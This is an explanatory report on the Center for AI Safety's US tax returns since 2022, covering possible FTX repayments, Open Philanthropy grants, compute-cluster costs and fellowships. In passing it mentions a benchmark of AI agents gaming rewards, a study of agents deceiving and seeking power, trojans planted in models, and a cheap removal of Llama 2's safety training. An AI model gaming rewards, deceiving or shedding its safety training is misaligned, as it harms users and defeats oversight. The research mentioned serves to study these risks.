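# The Center for AI Safety's Form 990 filings since 2022: revenue, compute and pay

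## What the Center for AI Safety is and how to read its tax returns

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a San Francisco charity that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist with a doctorate from Berkeley, and Oliver Zhang founded it in April 2022, and Hendrycks still directs it. Outside the field, people mostly know CAIS for a short public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Over 700 researchers and public figures signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

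The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes three kinds of work on its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*: research, field-building and advocacy. Its researchers publish papers and tests, such as CheatBench (September 2026), which measures how AI agents game their rewards. Field-building means bringing more people into AI safety and supporting their work through courses, fellowships and a computing cluster that outside researchers use for free. Advocacy, as described to donors in *Help us mitigate AI risks*, covers advising government bodies and promoting AI safety more widely. A charity may lobby only within limits, and a separate organization, the CAIS Action Fund, does the heavier lobbying.

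Tax records list the charity under two names, Center for AI Safety, Inc. and Center for Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc, so the safest search term is its tax number (EIN), 88-1751310. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognized CAIS as tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) in January 2023, which lets US donors deduct their gifts. Tax-exempt status generally starts from the date an organization was formed, provided it applied within 27 months. CAIS was recognized nine months after it was formed, so the exemption should also cover gifts made in 2022.

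### The parts of Form 990

As a condition of their tax exemption, charities with at least $200,000 in yearly receipts or $500,000 in assets must file Form 990 each year, and most of it is public. The form is an information return, which means the charity uses it to report its money, activities and management, not to calculate a tax bill. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) describe twelve numbered parts and a set of lettered attachments, called schedules. A reader interested in money needs about half of them.

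Filers report revenue in Part VIII, with gifts and grants on line 1, separate from fees and interest on savings. Within line 1, they list a few sources separately, such as government grants and related organizations, and combine the rest in a single catch-all. For a charity funded by private philanthropy, the catch-all is nearly all of its income, and it adds a foundation's $5 million and an individual's $50 into the same total.

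Filers report expenses in two parts of the form. Part IX lists spending by type, such as salaries, rent, travel and legal fees, and divides each amount among program services, management, and fundraising. Fellowships and stipends paid to people in the United States have their own row. Part III describes the filer's main programs and gives the cost of each, so the total cost of a CAIS fellowship program would be there.

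Part X is the balance sheet as of the last day of the year (31 December for CAIS). Assets include cash and "pledges and grants receivable", which is money that donors have promised but not yet paid. Net assets are assets minus debts and other liabilities. The filer splits net assets into those with donor restrictions, which it may use only for a stated purpose or after a stated date, and those without. Only a donor can create a restriction, so money that a charity's own board sets aside as a reserve still counts as unrestricted.

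Part XI ties one year to the next with a short sum:

*closing net assets = opening net assets + (revenue − expenses) + other changes*

The opening figure should match the closing figure on the previous year's return, so readers can easily check one filing against the next. "Other changes" covers gains and losses on investments the charity still holds, corrections of past errors, and refunds of old gifts. When a charity returns a gift it received in an earlier year, the IRS tells it to enter the refund in Part XI and itemize it on Schedule O, the attachment for written explanations, rather than subtract it from the current year's revenue. A charity that returns a large donation can therefore report healthy revenue, or even a surplus, and still end the year poorer. A reader who suspects that a bankrupt donor's estate has recovered money from a charity should check Part XI and Schedule O before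 drawing conclusions from the revenue line.

The table in Part VII shows each listed person's "reportable compensation", usually the larger of two taxable-wage figures on their W-2 wage form, with benefits and other pay in a separate column. Schedule J breaks the amounts down further, into categories such as base salary and bonus, for listed people whose total exceeds $150,000. Part VII and Schedule J always use the calendar year, while Part IX follows the charity's own books, so their figures for the same person's pay can differ and still be correct.

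A Form 990 is not an audit. In Part XII, the filer states its accounting method and whether an independent accountant audited, reviewed or only compiled its financial statements.

### Why a surplus need not be spare cash

The accounting method matters a good deal for grant-funded charities because it determines when they record income. A charity using the cash basis records income when the money arrives, while one using the accrual basis records it when it gains the right to the money. For an unconditional grant, that is when the funder promises it.

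Suppose a foundation promises a small charity $3 million, payable in three yearly instalments of $1 million starting at once, and the charity has no other income. It spends $900,000 in the first year and $1 million in each of the next two. Its accrual accounts would look like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.0m | $0 | $0 |
| Expenses | $0.9m | $1.0m | $1.0m |
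| Surplus or deficit | +$2.1m | −$1.0m | −$1.0m |
| Cash at year end | $0.1m | $0.1m | $0.1m |
| Instalments still owed | $2.0m | $1.0m | $0 |
| Net assets | $2.1m | $1.1m | $0.1m |

The charity receives $1 million in each of the three years, spends about that much and keeps $100,000 in the bank. Yet its returns would show a large surplus followed by two years of large losses, and someone who read only the first year's return might conclude that it had $2.1 million to spare.

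A dollar due in two years is worth less than a dollar today, so an accrual filer that follows the usual nonprofit accounting standard records a multi-year grant at its present value and adds the difference in later years. The IRS uses the same method in an example for Schedule A, the attachment on public support. At a discount rate of 5%, the invented charity would report about $2.86 million in the first year and the remaining $0.14 million over the following two. The IRS accepts this treatment but does not require it.

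Two lines of the balance sheet show how much of a surplus is available to spend. Much of the money has yet to arrive if pledges and grants receivable are large, and the charity can't spend it freely if donor-restricted net assets are large, even if the cash is already in the bank.

### What a public copy leaves out

The biggest gap in the public returns is donors' names, which a 501(c)(3) charity reports only to the IRS, on Schedule B. It must generally list anyone who gave $5,000 or more in the year. For charities with broad public support, and for new ones in their first five years that expect to have it, the threshold is 2% of total contributions if that is higher. Such a charity with $10 million in contributions could leave out every donor who gave $200,000 or less.

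The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) allow a charity to withhold contributors' names and addresses from the public, but not the amounts they gave, unless those would clearly identify the contributor. In practice, readers may not see the amounts either. The law firm Adler & Colvin noted in *Exempt Organizations Can Redact Donor Identifying Information From IRS Form 990* (2015) that the IRS must black out donor details before it releases a return, and that copies from the GuideStar database, now part of Candid, did not include Schedule B at all. Readers may be able to find some names in a charity's original application for exemption, which the IRS says are open to the public in *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. But its Form 990 instructions suggest otherwise, so a request for an application on that ground will probably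 be disputed.

Most individual salaries are missing too. Part VII lists all officers and board members, even if they are unpaid. It also lists "key employees", who earn over $150,000 and have authority over the whole organization or at least a tenth of it, and up to five of the best-paid remaining current employees, if they earn over $100,000. Everyone else's pay appears only within the salary totals in Part IX. CAIS had five employees at the end of 2022, but the pay table in its first return, whose text the data site Intellispect reproduces in *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, gives a salary only for Hendrycks. Filers must also state how many people they paid over $100,000, so readers can work out how many well-paid staff the table omits.

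A Form 990 shows what a charity spent on its programs, but the totals depend on the charity's own judgment. If its accounting system does not already divide costs among programs, management and fundraising, the IRS allows "any reasonable method" of doing so. When an employee spends 40% of the time on fundraising and 60% on running a program, the salary should be split in those proportions, which the charity has to estimate. A chief executive's pay normally counts as management, except for time spent directly supervising programs, which the charity also estimates. CAIS reported that its compute cluster cost $2.8 million in 2023, a figure that the charity database Impala repeats in *Center for AI Safety Inc*. That figure is CAIS's own allocation of costs, not a supplier's invoice for computing time. Two charities with identical spending could report different program totals, so these figures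 are more useful for following one organization over time than for ranking it against others.

### Finding a gift in the funder's return

CAIS's public returns don't have to name its donors, but some donors must name CAIS in their own returns. A private foundation files Form 990-PF instead of Form 990 and lists on it the organizations it paid. Its Schedule B is also public. A public charity must list each US organization to which it gave more than $5,000 on Schedule I of its Form 990. Data companies collect these entries and sort them by recipient, which is how gifts to CAIS from Good Ventures, a private foundation, become public.

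This method can't identify every donor. Individuals' tax returns are confidential, so when a person gives directly, neither side's return publicly identifies the gift. Many wealthy donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity that pays out grants on the donor's advice. The sponsor's return names the sponsor and the recipient but not the donor. Several of CAIS's known funders, including the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, sponsor such funds.

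Dates are harder to match than names. In the invented example above, a foundation that records grants as it pays them would report $1 million in each of three years, while the charity would report $3 million in one year. Some funders also close their books in June or September, so a grant made in autumn can appear in a return labelled with the following year.

For example, the charity database Cause IQ, in *Center for AI Safety*, lists two Good Ventures gifts alongside CAIS's accounts for 2022. The gifts total $9.2 million, but CAIS's entire revenue that year was $6.7 million, so CAIS can't have counted both in full as 2022 revenue. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another compilation from funders' returns, dates both to 2023. That is when the foundation recorded the payments, but CAIS may have counted them as revenue in a different year, and only CAIS's return for each year can narrow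 that down.

### Where the returns appear, and how late

Anyone can read the returns for free on Nonprofit Explorer, a database run by the news organization ProPublica. Candid also holds copies, and the IRS offers the original files for download. ProPublica notes on every entry, including *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, that the listing may not reflect later amendments to a return. A charity must also supply copies on request, but only for three years after the return was due or, if later, was filed. For CAIS's 2022 return, that duty ended in November 2026, so the databases are now the dependable source.

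The returns become public slowly. A charity that uses the calendar year for its accounts has until 15 May to file and can get an automatic extension. *Understanding Form 990-PF*, from the tax-software company Tax990, gives the extension as six months, and the same extension form is used for Form 990 and Form 990-PF. The IRS received CAIS's 2022 return on 15 November 2023, the last day of such an extension. Cause IQ posted the figures on 9 January 2024, more than a year after the period they describe. Cause IQ records that the Action Fund's first return arrived on 15 November 2024 and went online the following 9 January.

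CAIS's return for 2025 does not appear to be public yet, as of early December 2026. Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a May 2026 listing under CAIS's EIN, gave 2024 as the latest year on file, and so did Impala in June. Both listings are from well before the extended deadline for 2025 returns, 16 November 2026, so CAIS may have filed since. ProPublica had at least one other organization's return for December 2025, *California Merchants Safety Association*, online by July, so the databases themselves were not the obstacle. If CAIS filed at the deadline again and its return takes the usual eight weeks to appear, its 2025 figures should be public in January 2027. Impala already lists some 2025 grants to CAIS, from Good Ventures, Founders Pledge and the DW Gore Family Foundation.

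## The 2022 return: a first year and the FTX money

CAIS reported revenue of $6,660,060 for 2022, although it existed for only the last nine months of the year and ended it with five employees. It spent $816,760 and still had nearly $5.9 million in the bank on 31 December, seven weeks after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had probably supplied most of the money.

### The first year's accounts

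The table gives the main figures from the return, as Intellispect reproduces them.

| | 2022 |
|---|---|
| Contributions | $6,658,500 |
| Other revenue | $1,560 |
| Total revenue | $6,660,060 |
| Expenses | $816,760 |
| Cash at year end | $5,896,229 |
| Grants receivable | $0 |
| Prepaid expenses | $47,185 |
| Liabilities | $100,114 |
| Net assets with donor restrictions | $5,841,740 |
| Net assets without donor restrictions | $1,560 |

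CAIS started the year with no net assets, and its closing net assets of $5,843,300 equal its surplus for the year. The return therefore includes no refund or correction outside ordinary revenue and expenses.

The $1,560 of other revenue consisted of $1,513 in miscellaneous income and $47 in investment income, according to Cause IQ. CAIS reported all its cash as non-interest-bearing, which explains why it earned so little on a balance of millions. The same $1,560 appears at the bottom of the table as CAIS's entire unrestricted net assets, so on paper it could freely use almost none of its $5.8 million. The matching figures show that CAIS treated every donated dollar as restricted and charged all its spending against those gifts.

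Staff cost about $392,000 including payroll taxes and benefits, just under half of all spending. Rent came to $92,893, legal fees to $18,083, travel to $16,263 and accounting to $625. The expenses Intellispect lists add up to about $196,000 less than total expenses. The difference is probably in the extra lines where Form 990 filers name their own expense categories.

CAIS used the money to host a machine-learning safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The workshop drew over 140 papers. CAIS also ran a competition to detect "trojans", hidden behaviors planted in an AI model, and 70 teams submitted more than 1,200 entries. It also started a fellowship for philosophers, but it reported no grants to individuals in 2022, so most of the fellowship's cost probably fell in the following year.

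### What FTX wanted from CAIS

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Several AI safety groups had taken FTX money. New managers under John J. Ray III took over the company and began recovering what they could for its customers and other creditors.

US bankruptcy law lets an estate claw back payments that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed, if the company got nothing of comparable value in return. This applies even if the recipient didn't know of any wrongdoing. A donation almost always meets the condition on value, and FTX made its payments to CAIS in about the last six months before it filed.

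On 25 October 2023, the FTX estate asked the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena against CAIS. According to the motion, FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022, and the estate wanted information about the payments and any related contracts (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information*, 2023). The estate did not ask the court to order repayment in this motion.

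PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) quotes more of the filing, placing the payments between May and September 2022 and stating that CAIS "rejected the Debtors' requests to voluntarily provide an accounting". The two sides spoke by phone on 22 August 2023 and exchanged emails from 2 to 6 October without agreeing. FTX sent a formal request on 10 October, which it said CAIS did not answer.

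All of this is FTX's account. PYMNTS asked CAIS for comment but had received none by publication, and CAIS does not appear to have given its side in public since. A charity can reasonably prefer that a court decide what it must hand over, so declining an informal request is not evidence of wrongdoing.

### Was nearly all the revenue FTX money?

FTX's figure of "at least" $6.5 million is close to CAIS's total contributions. If all that money went to this corporation and CAIS recorded it in 2022, all other donors combined gave at most $158,500, or 2.4% of the total.

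Most of the money CAIS reported for 2022 may instead have come from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists a grant of $5,160,000 awarded in November 2022. The grant and the FTX payments add up to at least $11.66 million, far more than CAIS reported. If CAIS counted the grant in 2022, only $1,498,500 of the reported money came from other sources, and at least $5 million of the FTX money must be in some other set of accounts. That could happen if another charity held the money on CAIS's behalf, a common arrangement for new projects that do not yet have their own tax exemption. But FTX named CAIS as the recipient, and there is no public evidence of such an intermediary.

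The $5,843,300 surplus, plus $100,114 of unpaid bills and other liabilities, minus $47,185 of prepaid expenses, equals the $5,896,229 in cash that CAIS reported. Donors had therefore paid in full everything that CAIS counted as revenue. If that revenue included the Open Philanthropy grant, the money must have arrived within two months of the award.

Good Ventures, the foundation that paid the grant, could have paid it that quickly. Its *Form 990-PF* lists the $5,160,000 as paid, but the form covers July 2022 to June 2023 and gives no payment dates. Grantable dates the gift to 2023, but that may refer to the foundation's fiscal year, which ended in 2023 and included the last two months of 2022.

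The return lists no grants receivable, which weakens the view that nearly all the revenue came from FTX. CAIS reported prepaid expenses and unpaid bills, which suggests that it used the accrual method. Under that method, CAIS should have recorded an unconditional promise made in November and still unpaid at year end as both revenue and money owed to it, but the return shows neither.

The timing of CAIS's tax exemption, which the IRS recognized only in January 2023, could explain the discrepancy. A private foundation that pays an organization without public-charity status generally has to monitor how the recipient spends the money and report on it, a duty known as expenditure responsibility. Good Ventures therefore had a reason to wait for the IRS's decision, and its return does list CAIS as a public charity. If the grant depended on IRS recognition, or if the parties signed the agreement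 after the end of 2022, CAIS would have had nothing to record that year. This is an inference from the dates, and Good Ventures may have used CAIS's later status when it prepared the return.

The restrictions are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Open Philanthropy described its grant as general support, which a charity would normally treat as unrestricted unless the funder intended it for a later period, but CAIS treated all its contributions as restricted. Gifts from FTX for particular projects would explain this better, though a bookkeeper may also have put every donation in one category.

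Cause IQ also lists an undated $909,000 gift from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate. If CAIS received the gift in 2022, it cannot also have recorded the full $6.5 million from FTX that year, but FTX could still have supplied more than $5.7 million of the total.

FTX probably supplied nearly all of CAIS's 2022 revenue (perhaps 85% likely). For the Open Philanthropy explanation to be right, Good Ventures must have paid quickly, at least $5 million of FTX money must be accounted for elsewhere, and the close match between the two totals must be a coincidence. Knowing when Good Ventures paid would largely settle the question.

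### Why the balance sheet shows no debt to FTX

The 2022 return reached the IRS three weeks after FTX filed its motion. CAIS reported liabilities of $100,114, all accounts payable and accrued expenses. That total did not include the disputed $6.5 million, which accounting rules did not necessarily require CAIS to record as a liability.

Under ASC 450-20, the US standard on uncertain losses, an organization must record a liability when a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. If it can estimate only a range, it records the best estimate within the range, or the lowest amount if no estimate is better than the others. If a loss is reasonably possible but less than probable, the organization describes the risk in the notes to its financial statements without recording a liability. It usually doesn't have to disclose a remote risk.

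FTX was already bankrupt on 31 December 2022, so CAIS should have taken into account anything it learned about a possible claim before it finished its 2022 financial statements, even after the year ended. If it finished them in the summer of 2023, it may have known little. By the time it filed the return, it knew that FTX was investigating the payments, but FTX had publicly asked only for information. An accountant could reasonably have judged repayment possible but not yet probable.

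In that case, a warning belonged in the notes to the financial statements, which Form 990 does not generally include. The IRS also doesn't require filers to follow this accounting standard on the return. The low liabilities figure is therefore weak evidence about whether CAIS expected to give the money back.

At the end of 2022, CAIS had enough cash to repay 91% of the $6.5 million, not counting any later payment from Open Philanthropy.

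### How other recipients handled FTX money

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as intended, was in a similar position on a smaller scale. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside during the bankruptcy and by 2024 had returned it, less legal and administrative expenses.

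ARC said its decision was straightforward because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to replace the money. It thought the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent the money and were less likely to raise more. If most of CAIS's revenue came from FTX, its situation at the end of 2022 was closer to ARC's, because it had spent only about an eighth of that year's income.

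Open Philanthropy also funded both charities. In November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, it awarded ARC $1,250,000, exactly the amount of ARC's FTX grant. It made its award to CAIS the same month. That award may also have been meant to replace FTX funding, but it was $1.3 million smaller than the FTX payments, and Open Philanthropy labeled it "general support," which doesn't establish the motive.

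Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States that housed several effective altruism projects, repaid far more. It paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to all the FTX money it received in 2022. In return, the estate dropped its claim to about $2.7 million that FTX had sent the US charity in 2018 and 2019. Habryka pointed out the US charity's share of the repayment, about $22.5 million, in a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter there thought the charity had probably concluded that it had no workable defense for the 2022 payments. CAIS may have faced the same problem, since FTX also paid it in 2022.

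The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX funds through a settlement. But the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, asked the judge in November 2023 to throw out the estate's subpoena, as Lever (2023) reported in *Effective Altruism Org Seeks To Quash FTX Subpoena*.

### The missing outcome

No outcome of FTX's inquiry into CAIS appears to be public as of December 2026. There is no known lawsuit, settlement or ruling on the subpoena request, and CAIS does not appear to have announced a repayment.

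That silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estate could settle claims of this size with little publicity. CoinDesk's *FTX Debtors Revise Settlement Proposal After Objection From U.S. Trustee* (2023) describes a proposed fast track for settlements worth up to $7 million. FTX would notify the creditors' committees and the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, and list completed deals in monthly reports. *FTX Gets Approval To Fast-Track Claims Under $15M* (Sullivan, 2023) reports that the judge approved the procedures on 23 August 2023, with a $15 million cap on eligible claims. That was the day after the phone call between FTX and CAIS. A claim for $6.5 million would be below both limits. The US arm of Effective Ventures owed too much for the fast track, and its settlement became public through a separate court motion.

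The other possibility is that the claim lapsed. The estate generally had until November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy filing, to sue recipients. It could sue later only if a recipient had signed a tolling agreement, which extends the deadline. If the estate neither sued CAIS in time nor signed such an agreement with it, the estate probably lost its chance to recover the money.

A quiet settlement seems more likely than a lapsed claim. FTX had already gone to court over the payments, CAIS had held enough cash to make a claim worthwhile, and other recipients had agreed to pay in full. CAIS had also received millions directly, whereas the many groups that the estate called uneconomical to sue, in its motion on Effective Ventures, were smaller and had received FTX money second-hand. CAIS's 2023 return shows an unexplained fall in net assets, which is consistent with a repayment but doesn't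 prove one. The estate's monthly settlement reports, in Delaware bankruptcy case 22-11068, are the best place to check.

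## The 2023 return: Open Philanthropy's grants, the compute cluster and fellowships

In its first full year, CAIS reported revenue of $16,089,191, more than twice the 2022 figure, and expenses of $8,134,449, about ten times those of 2022. The surplus was $7,954,742, but net assets rose by only $2.69 million, from $5,843,300 to $8,538,240, leaving $5.26 million of the surplus unexplained.

### Open Philanthropy's four grants

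Much of the revenue probably came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended four grants to CAIS between November 2022 and October 2023. The amounts and purposes below come from Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' records.

| Awarded | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy Fellowship, a workshop, and prizes for competitions at NeurIPS 2022 |
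| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support, as an "exit grant" |
| **Total** | **$12,485,288** | |

If CAIS recorded all four grants in 2023, they made up 78% of that year's revenue. Without the November 2022 grant, the three that Open Philanthropy awarded in 2023 make up 46%.

The size of CAIS's 2023 revenue suggests that CAIS counted the November grant that year. If it hadn't, other donors must have given nearly $8.8 million, and very little of that appears in funders' tax returns. For 2023, Grantable lists only two gifts to CAIS from funders other than Good Ventures: $1,455,200 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $50,000 from Daffy Charitable Fund. This evidence is limited because wealthy individuals can give directly without leaving a public record.

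Even the Silicon Valley gift may have been Open Philanthropy's money. Good Ventures Foundation's return for July 2022 to June 2023 lists the $5,160,000 and $4,025,729 grants as paid, but not the $1,433,000 grant awarded in February. The community foundation hosts donor-advised funds, and its gift was only $22,200 larger than that grant. Open Philanthropy may have paid the grant through such a fund, though the gift's recorded purpose is only "Sciences" and the similar amounts could be a coincidence.

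Accrual accounting would normally put the exit grant in 2023. If CAIS instead recorded it in 2024, the other three grants would come to 66% of 2023 revenue.

### The exit grant

A funder makes an exit grant when it plans to stop supporting an organization and wants to give it time to find other money. Open Philanthropy described its $1,866,559 exit grant to CAIS as "approximately one year of operational support", but at CAIS's 2023 rate of spending it would have lasted less than three months. Even without the compute cluster and field-building programs, CAIS spent about $4.1 million that year, more than twice the grant. Open Philanthropy may have been counting a narrower set of running costs, or expected CAIS to combine the grant with other income.

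Neither side appears to have given a reason for the exit. Open Philanthropy's grant page gives the grant's purpose but not why it would be the last, and CAIS's review of the year, published about two months later, did not mention the exit. Open Philanthropy had awarded CAIS $4 million for general support six months before the exit, so it may have changed its mind over the summer of 2023. By then the FTX estate was pressing CAIS for information, and CAIS's statement on extinction risk had made it far better known, but there is no public evidence that either influenced the decision.

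The exit may not have been final. Impala lists Good Ventures among CAIS's 2025 funders, but the database's grant dates are imprecise, so this could be an older payment.

### What the compute cluster cost

CAIS's largest known program expense in 2023 was a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips, which are designed for training and running AI models. Many university researchers cannot afford to experiment on large models, so CAIS lets them use the cluster for free and employs staff to support them. The cluster opened in February 2023, according to CAIS's year-in-review newsletter, *AISN #28* (2023). Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026) cites an archived CAIS page from 15 March 2023 that gave the size as 256 chips.

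CAIS put the program's cost at about $2.8 million. In the program description that Impala reproduces from the return, it reported 63 research projects, 36 papers published or under review, and more than 200 users. Dividing the cost by these figures gives some rough averages:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all expenses | $2.8m ÷ $8.13m | 34% |
| Cost per project | $2.8m ÷ 63 | $44,000 |
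| Cost per paper | $2.8m ÷ 36 | $78,000 |
| Cost per chip-hour, full year | $2.8m ÷ (256 × 8,760 hours) | $1.25 |
| Cost per chip-hour from 1 February | $2.8m ÷ (256 × 8,016 hours) | $1.36 |

The chip-hour figures assume that every chip was available all the time, and they count hours available, not hours used. If researchers kept the chips busy half the time, each hour of computing cost twice as much. But the $2.8 million probably includes support staff and perhaps a share of office costs, in which case the computing itself cost less than the table shows.

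The averages per project and per paper are less reliable. A project might use a few chips for a week or dozens for months, and some of the 63 projects were presumably unfinished at the end of the year. Many papers also had other funding, so $78,000 is not the full cost of producing one.

Some of the benefit went to CAIS itself. Its list of papers that used the cluster includes several with Hendrycks as an author, including one that tests whether AI agents deceive and seek power. Outside groups also used the cluster to produce well-known results. One group found that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. Another spent a few hundred dollars to remove most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, after which the model refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions.

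CAIS also surveyed the cluster's users. It wrote in the return that 70% of researchers said their projects would not have been possible "in their current scope" without the cluster, and that the other 30% said it significantly accelerated their work. In the newsletter, the same 70% is a share of the labs that responded. A lab may have many researchers, and CAIS did not publish the number of replies or the response rate.

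Respondents were receiving free computing time and had an interest in keeping it. Users who got little from the cluster may also have been less likely to reply, which could help explain why nobody in the published result reported a small benefit. The wording also allowed a researcher who could have run a slightly smaller experiment elsewhere to say truthfully that the project was impossible in its current scope. The survey is reasonable evidence that many users valued the cluster, but it can't show how much research would have been lost without it.

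### Rented or owned, and the cut to 80 chips

CAIS does not say in its descriptions of the program whether it rented or bought the chips. A charity records rent as an expense in the year it covers, but normally records expensive equipment it buys as an asset and spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. If CAIS bought the chips, the $2.8 million could be much less than it paid for them in 2023.

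CAIS probably rented the cluster's 256 chips (perhaps 90% likely). At the end of 2022 it reported no equipment, and its prepaid expenses of $47,185, listed by Intellispect, were too small to include a substantial deposit on that many chips. To own the cluster, CAIS would have had to buy it, install it and open it to users within about two months. Renting also makes it easier to cut a cluster's size sharply.

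Two parts of the 2023 return would help show whether CAIS bought or rented the chips. If it bought them, the equipment line in Part X should show a balance of millions of dollars. Part VII lists the five best-paid outside contractors that received more than $100,000, which would probably include a cloud-computing company if CAIS rented.

CAIS later reduced the cluster from 256 A100 chips to 80. It does not appear to have announced when or why. An undated earlier version of its cluster page still lists 256 chips and mentions an award from the December 2023 NeurIPS conference, so the cut came after that. By then CAIS had already limited new outside applications to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

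CAIS may have made the cut because it lost Open Philanthropy's support. If costs fell in proportion to the number of chips, the smaller cluster would cost about $875,000 a year, saving roughly $1.9 million. But a contract may have expired, or demand may have fallen after CAIS restricted access. Newer chips had also made the A100 less attractive for work on the largest models.

The number of papers the cluster supported rose at first, from 36 in the 2023 return to 77 in 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45*. Papers often appear months after the computing is done, so the count is a poor measure of how many chips CAIS was running in 2024.

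### Fellowships and prizes

CAIS assigned about $1.2 million of its 2023 expenses, or 15% of the total, to field-building. Besides fellowships, Impala's copy of the program description includes a technical course, an AI safety textbook, workshops for legal scholars, student scholarships, a competition and social events at research conferences.

CAIS reported in the return that it trained 291 students through its technical course, while in its newsletter it reported about 100 participants across two online cohorts. The larger figure may include people who took the course in another format, but CAIS did not explain the difference.

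The Philosophy Fellowship brought a dozen academic philosophers to CAIS for seven months. CAIS reported in its newsletter that they wrote 21 papers on subjects such as power-seeking AI and the moral status of AI agents, and started work on two books, three conference workshops and a special journal issue. Open Philanthropy funded the fellowship with its February 2023 grant of $1,433,000.

That grant was larger than CAIS's total field-building expenses for the year, even though the fellowship was only one of several programs. This may be partly because the grant also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness (the ability of AI systems to withstand inputs designed to make them fail), which CAIS may have counted as research. CAIS may also have spent some of the money in 2022, when it launched the fellowship, or after 2023. Dividing the grant by twelve fellows would therefore greatly overstate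 what each one received.

The same grant supported prizes for safety competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, although Open Philanthropy awarded the grant after the conference ended. CAIS helped run another competition at NeurIPS in 2023, with more than 125 teams and 3,400 entries. Open Philanthropy's description of the grant mentions only the 2022 prizes, so the money for the 2023 competition may have come from general funds or another organizer.

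Stipends and prizes for people in the United States belong on line 2 of Part IX, "grants and other assistance to domestic individuals". Payments to people abroad go on line 3. If the domestic total exceeds $5,000, the charity also completes part of Schedule I, which gives the type of assistance and number of recipients but not their names. A charity would instead report pay for fellows hired as employees under salaries, and might report pay for those hired as contractors under fees for services.

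CAIS reported nothing on either line for 2022, so it may not have paid that year's prizes until 2023, perhaps after the Open Philanthropy grant arrived. A co-organizer could also have paid them. These two lines in the 2023 return reflect what individuals received better than the $1.2 million program total, which can include staff time, venues and travel.

The 2023 accounts don't include two later programs. In 2024 CAIS announced SafeBench, a competition funded by Schmidt Sciences with $250,000 in prizes for new ways to measure AI safety. The entry deadline was in February 2025, so CAIS probably recorded the prizes as an expense that year. Its current AI and Society Fellowship, for scholars in fields such as law and economics, is too recent to appear in any published return. Grantable lists no gifts earmarked for the fellowship, but its list ends in 2024.

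### The missing $5.26 million

The sum that links one year's return to the next does not work for 2023 without a large adjustment:

| | |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the end of 2022 | $5,843,300 |
| Surplus for 2023 | + $7,954,742 |
| Expected net assets at the end of 2023 | $13,798,042 |
| Reported net assets at the end of 2023 | $8,538,240 |
| **Difference** | **−$5,259,802** |

Ordinary spending, including any grants CAIS made to other organizations, cannot explain the difference, because the surplus is calculated after subtracting that spending. Investment losses are not a plausible explanation either, since CAIS held no investments at the end of 2022. CAIS also could not have written off old pledges, because it had reported none.

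CAIS should have entered the adjustment in Part XI, on line 8 if it was correcting an earlier year or on line 9 if it was refunding an old gift, and explained it on Schedule O. The database summaries of CAIS's return omit these entries, so the explanations that follow are inferences from the totals.

CAIS may have repaid money to FTX, or set some aside to do so. The difference equals 81% of the $6.5 million that the FTX estate said it had paid CAIS, and a refund would reduce net assets without affecting the surplus. The two sides were still in dispute in late October 2023, which left little time for a repayment that year. But CAIS could have recorded the debt in its 2023 accounts without paying it by the end of December, if its accountants judged repayment probable while preparing those accounts the following year.

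The amount fits less well, because a full repayment by CAIS would have been at least $1.2 million larger than the gap. Effective Ventures and BERI returned all the FTX money they had received in 2022, but CAIS may have negotiated a discount or recorded the rest of the repayment elsewhere in its accounts.

Alternatively, CAIS may have included Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grant of $5,160,000 in its 2022 revenue, then decided that the grant belonged in 2023 and recorded it again. It would then have had to subtract the grant from its opening net assets to avoid counting it twice. That would explain all but $99,802 of the difference.

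This match is closer than the one with FTX, but the explanation requires more assumptions. If the 2022 revenue included the grant, at least $5 million of the FTX payments must be in another organization's accounts. Still, the close match is a reason to lower confidence that FTX supplied nearly all of CAIS's 2022 revenue, perhaps from 85% to 75%.

CAIS may also have restated its 2022 accounts for another reason. For example, an accountant could have decided that CAIS should have treated some of the FTX money as a debt from the start. The adjustment would then appear on line 8 as a correction, even though the FTX claim caused it.

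The most likely explanation is a repayment to FTX, or a reserve for one (about 60%). It could also be a grant moved from one year to the next (about 25%) or some other correction or error (about 15%).

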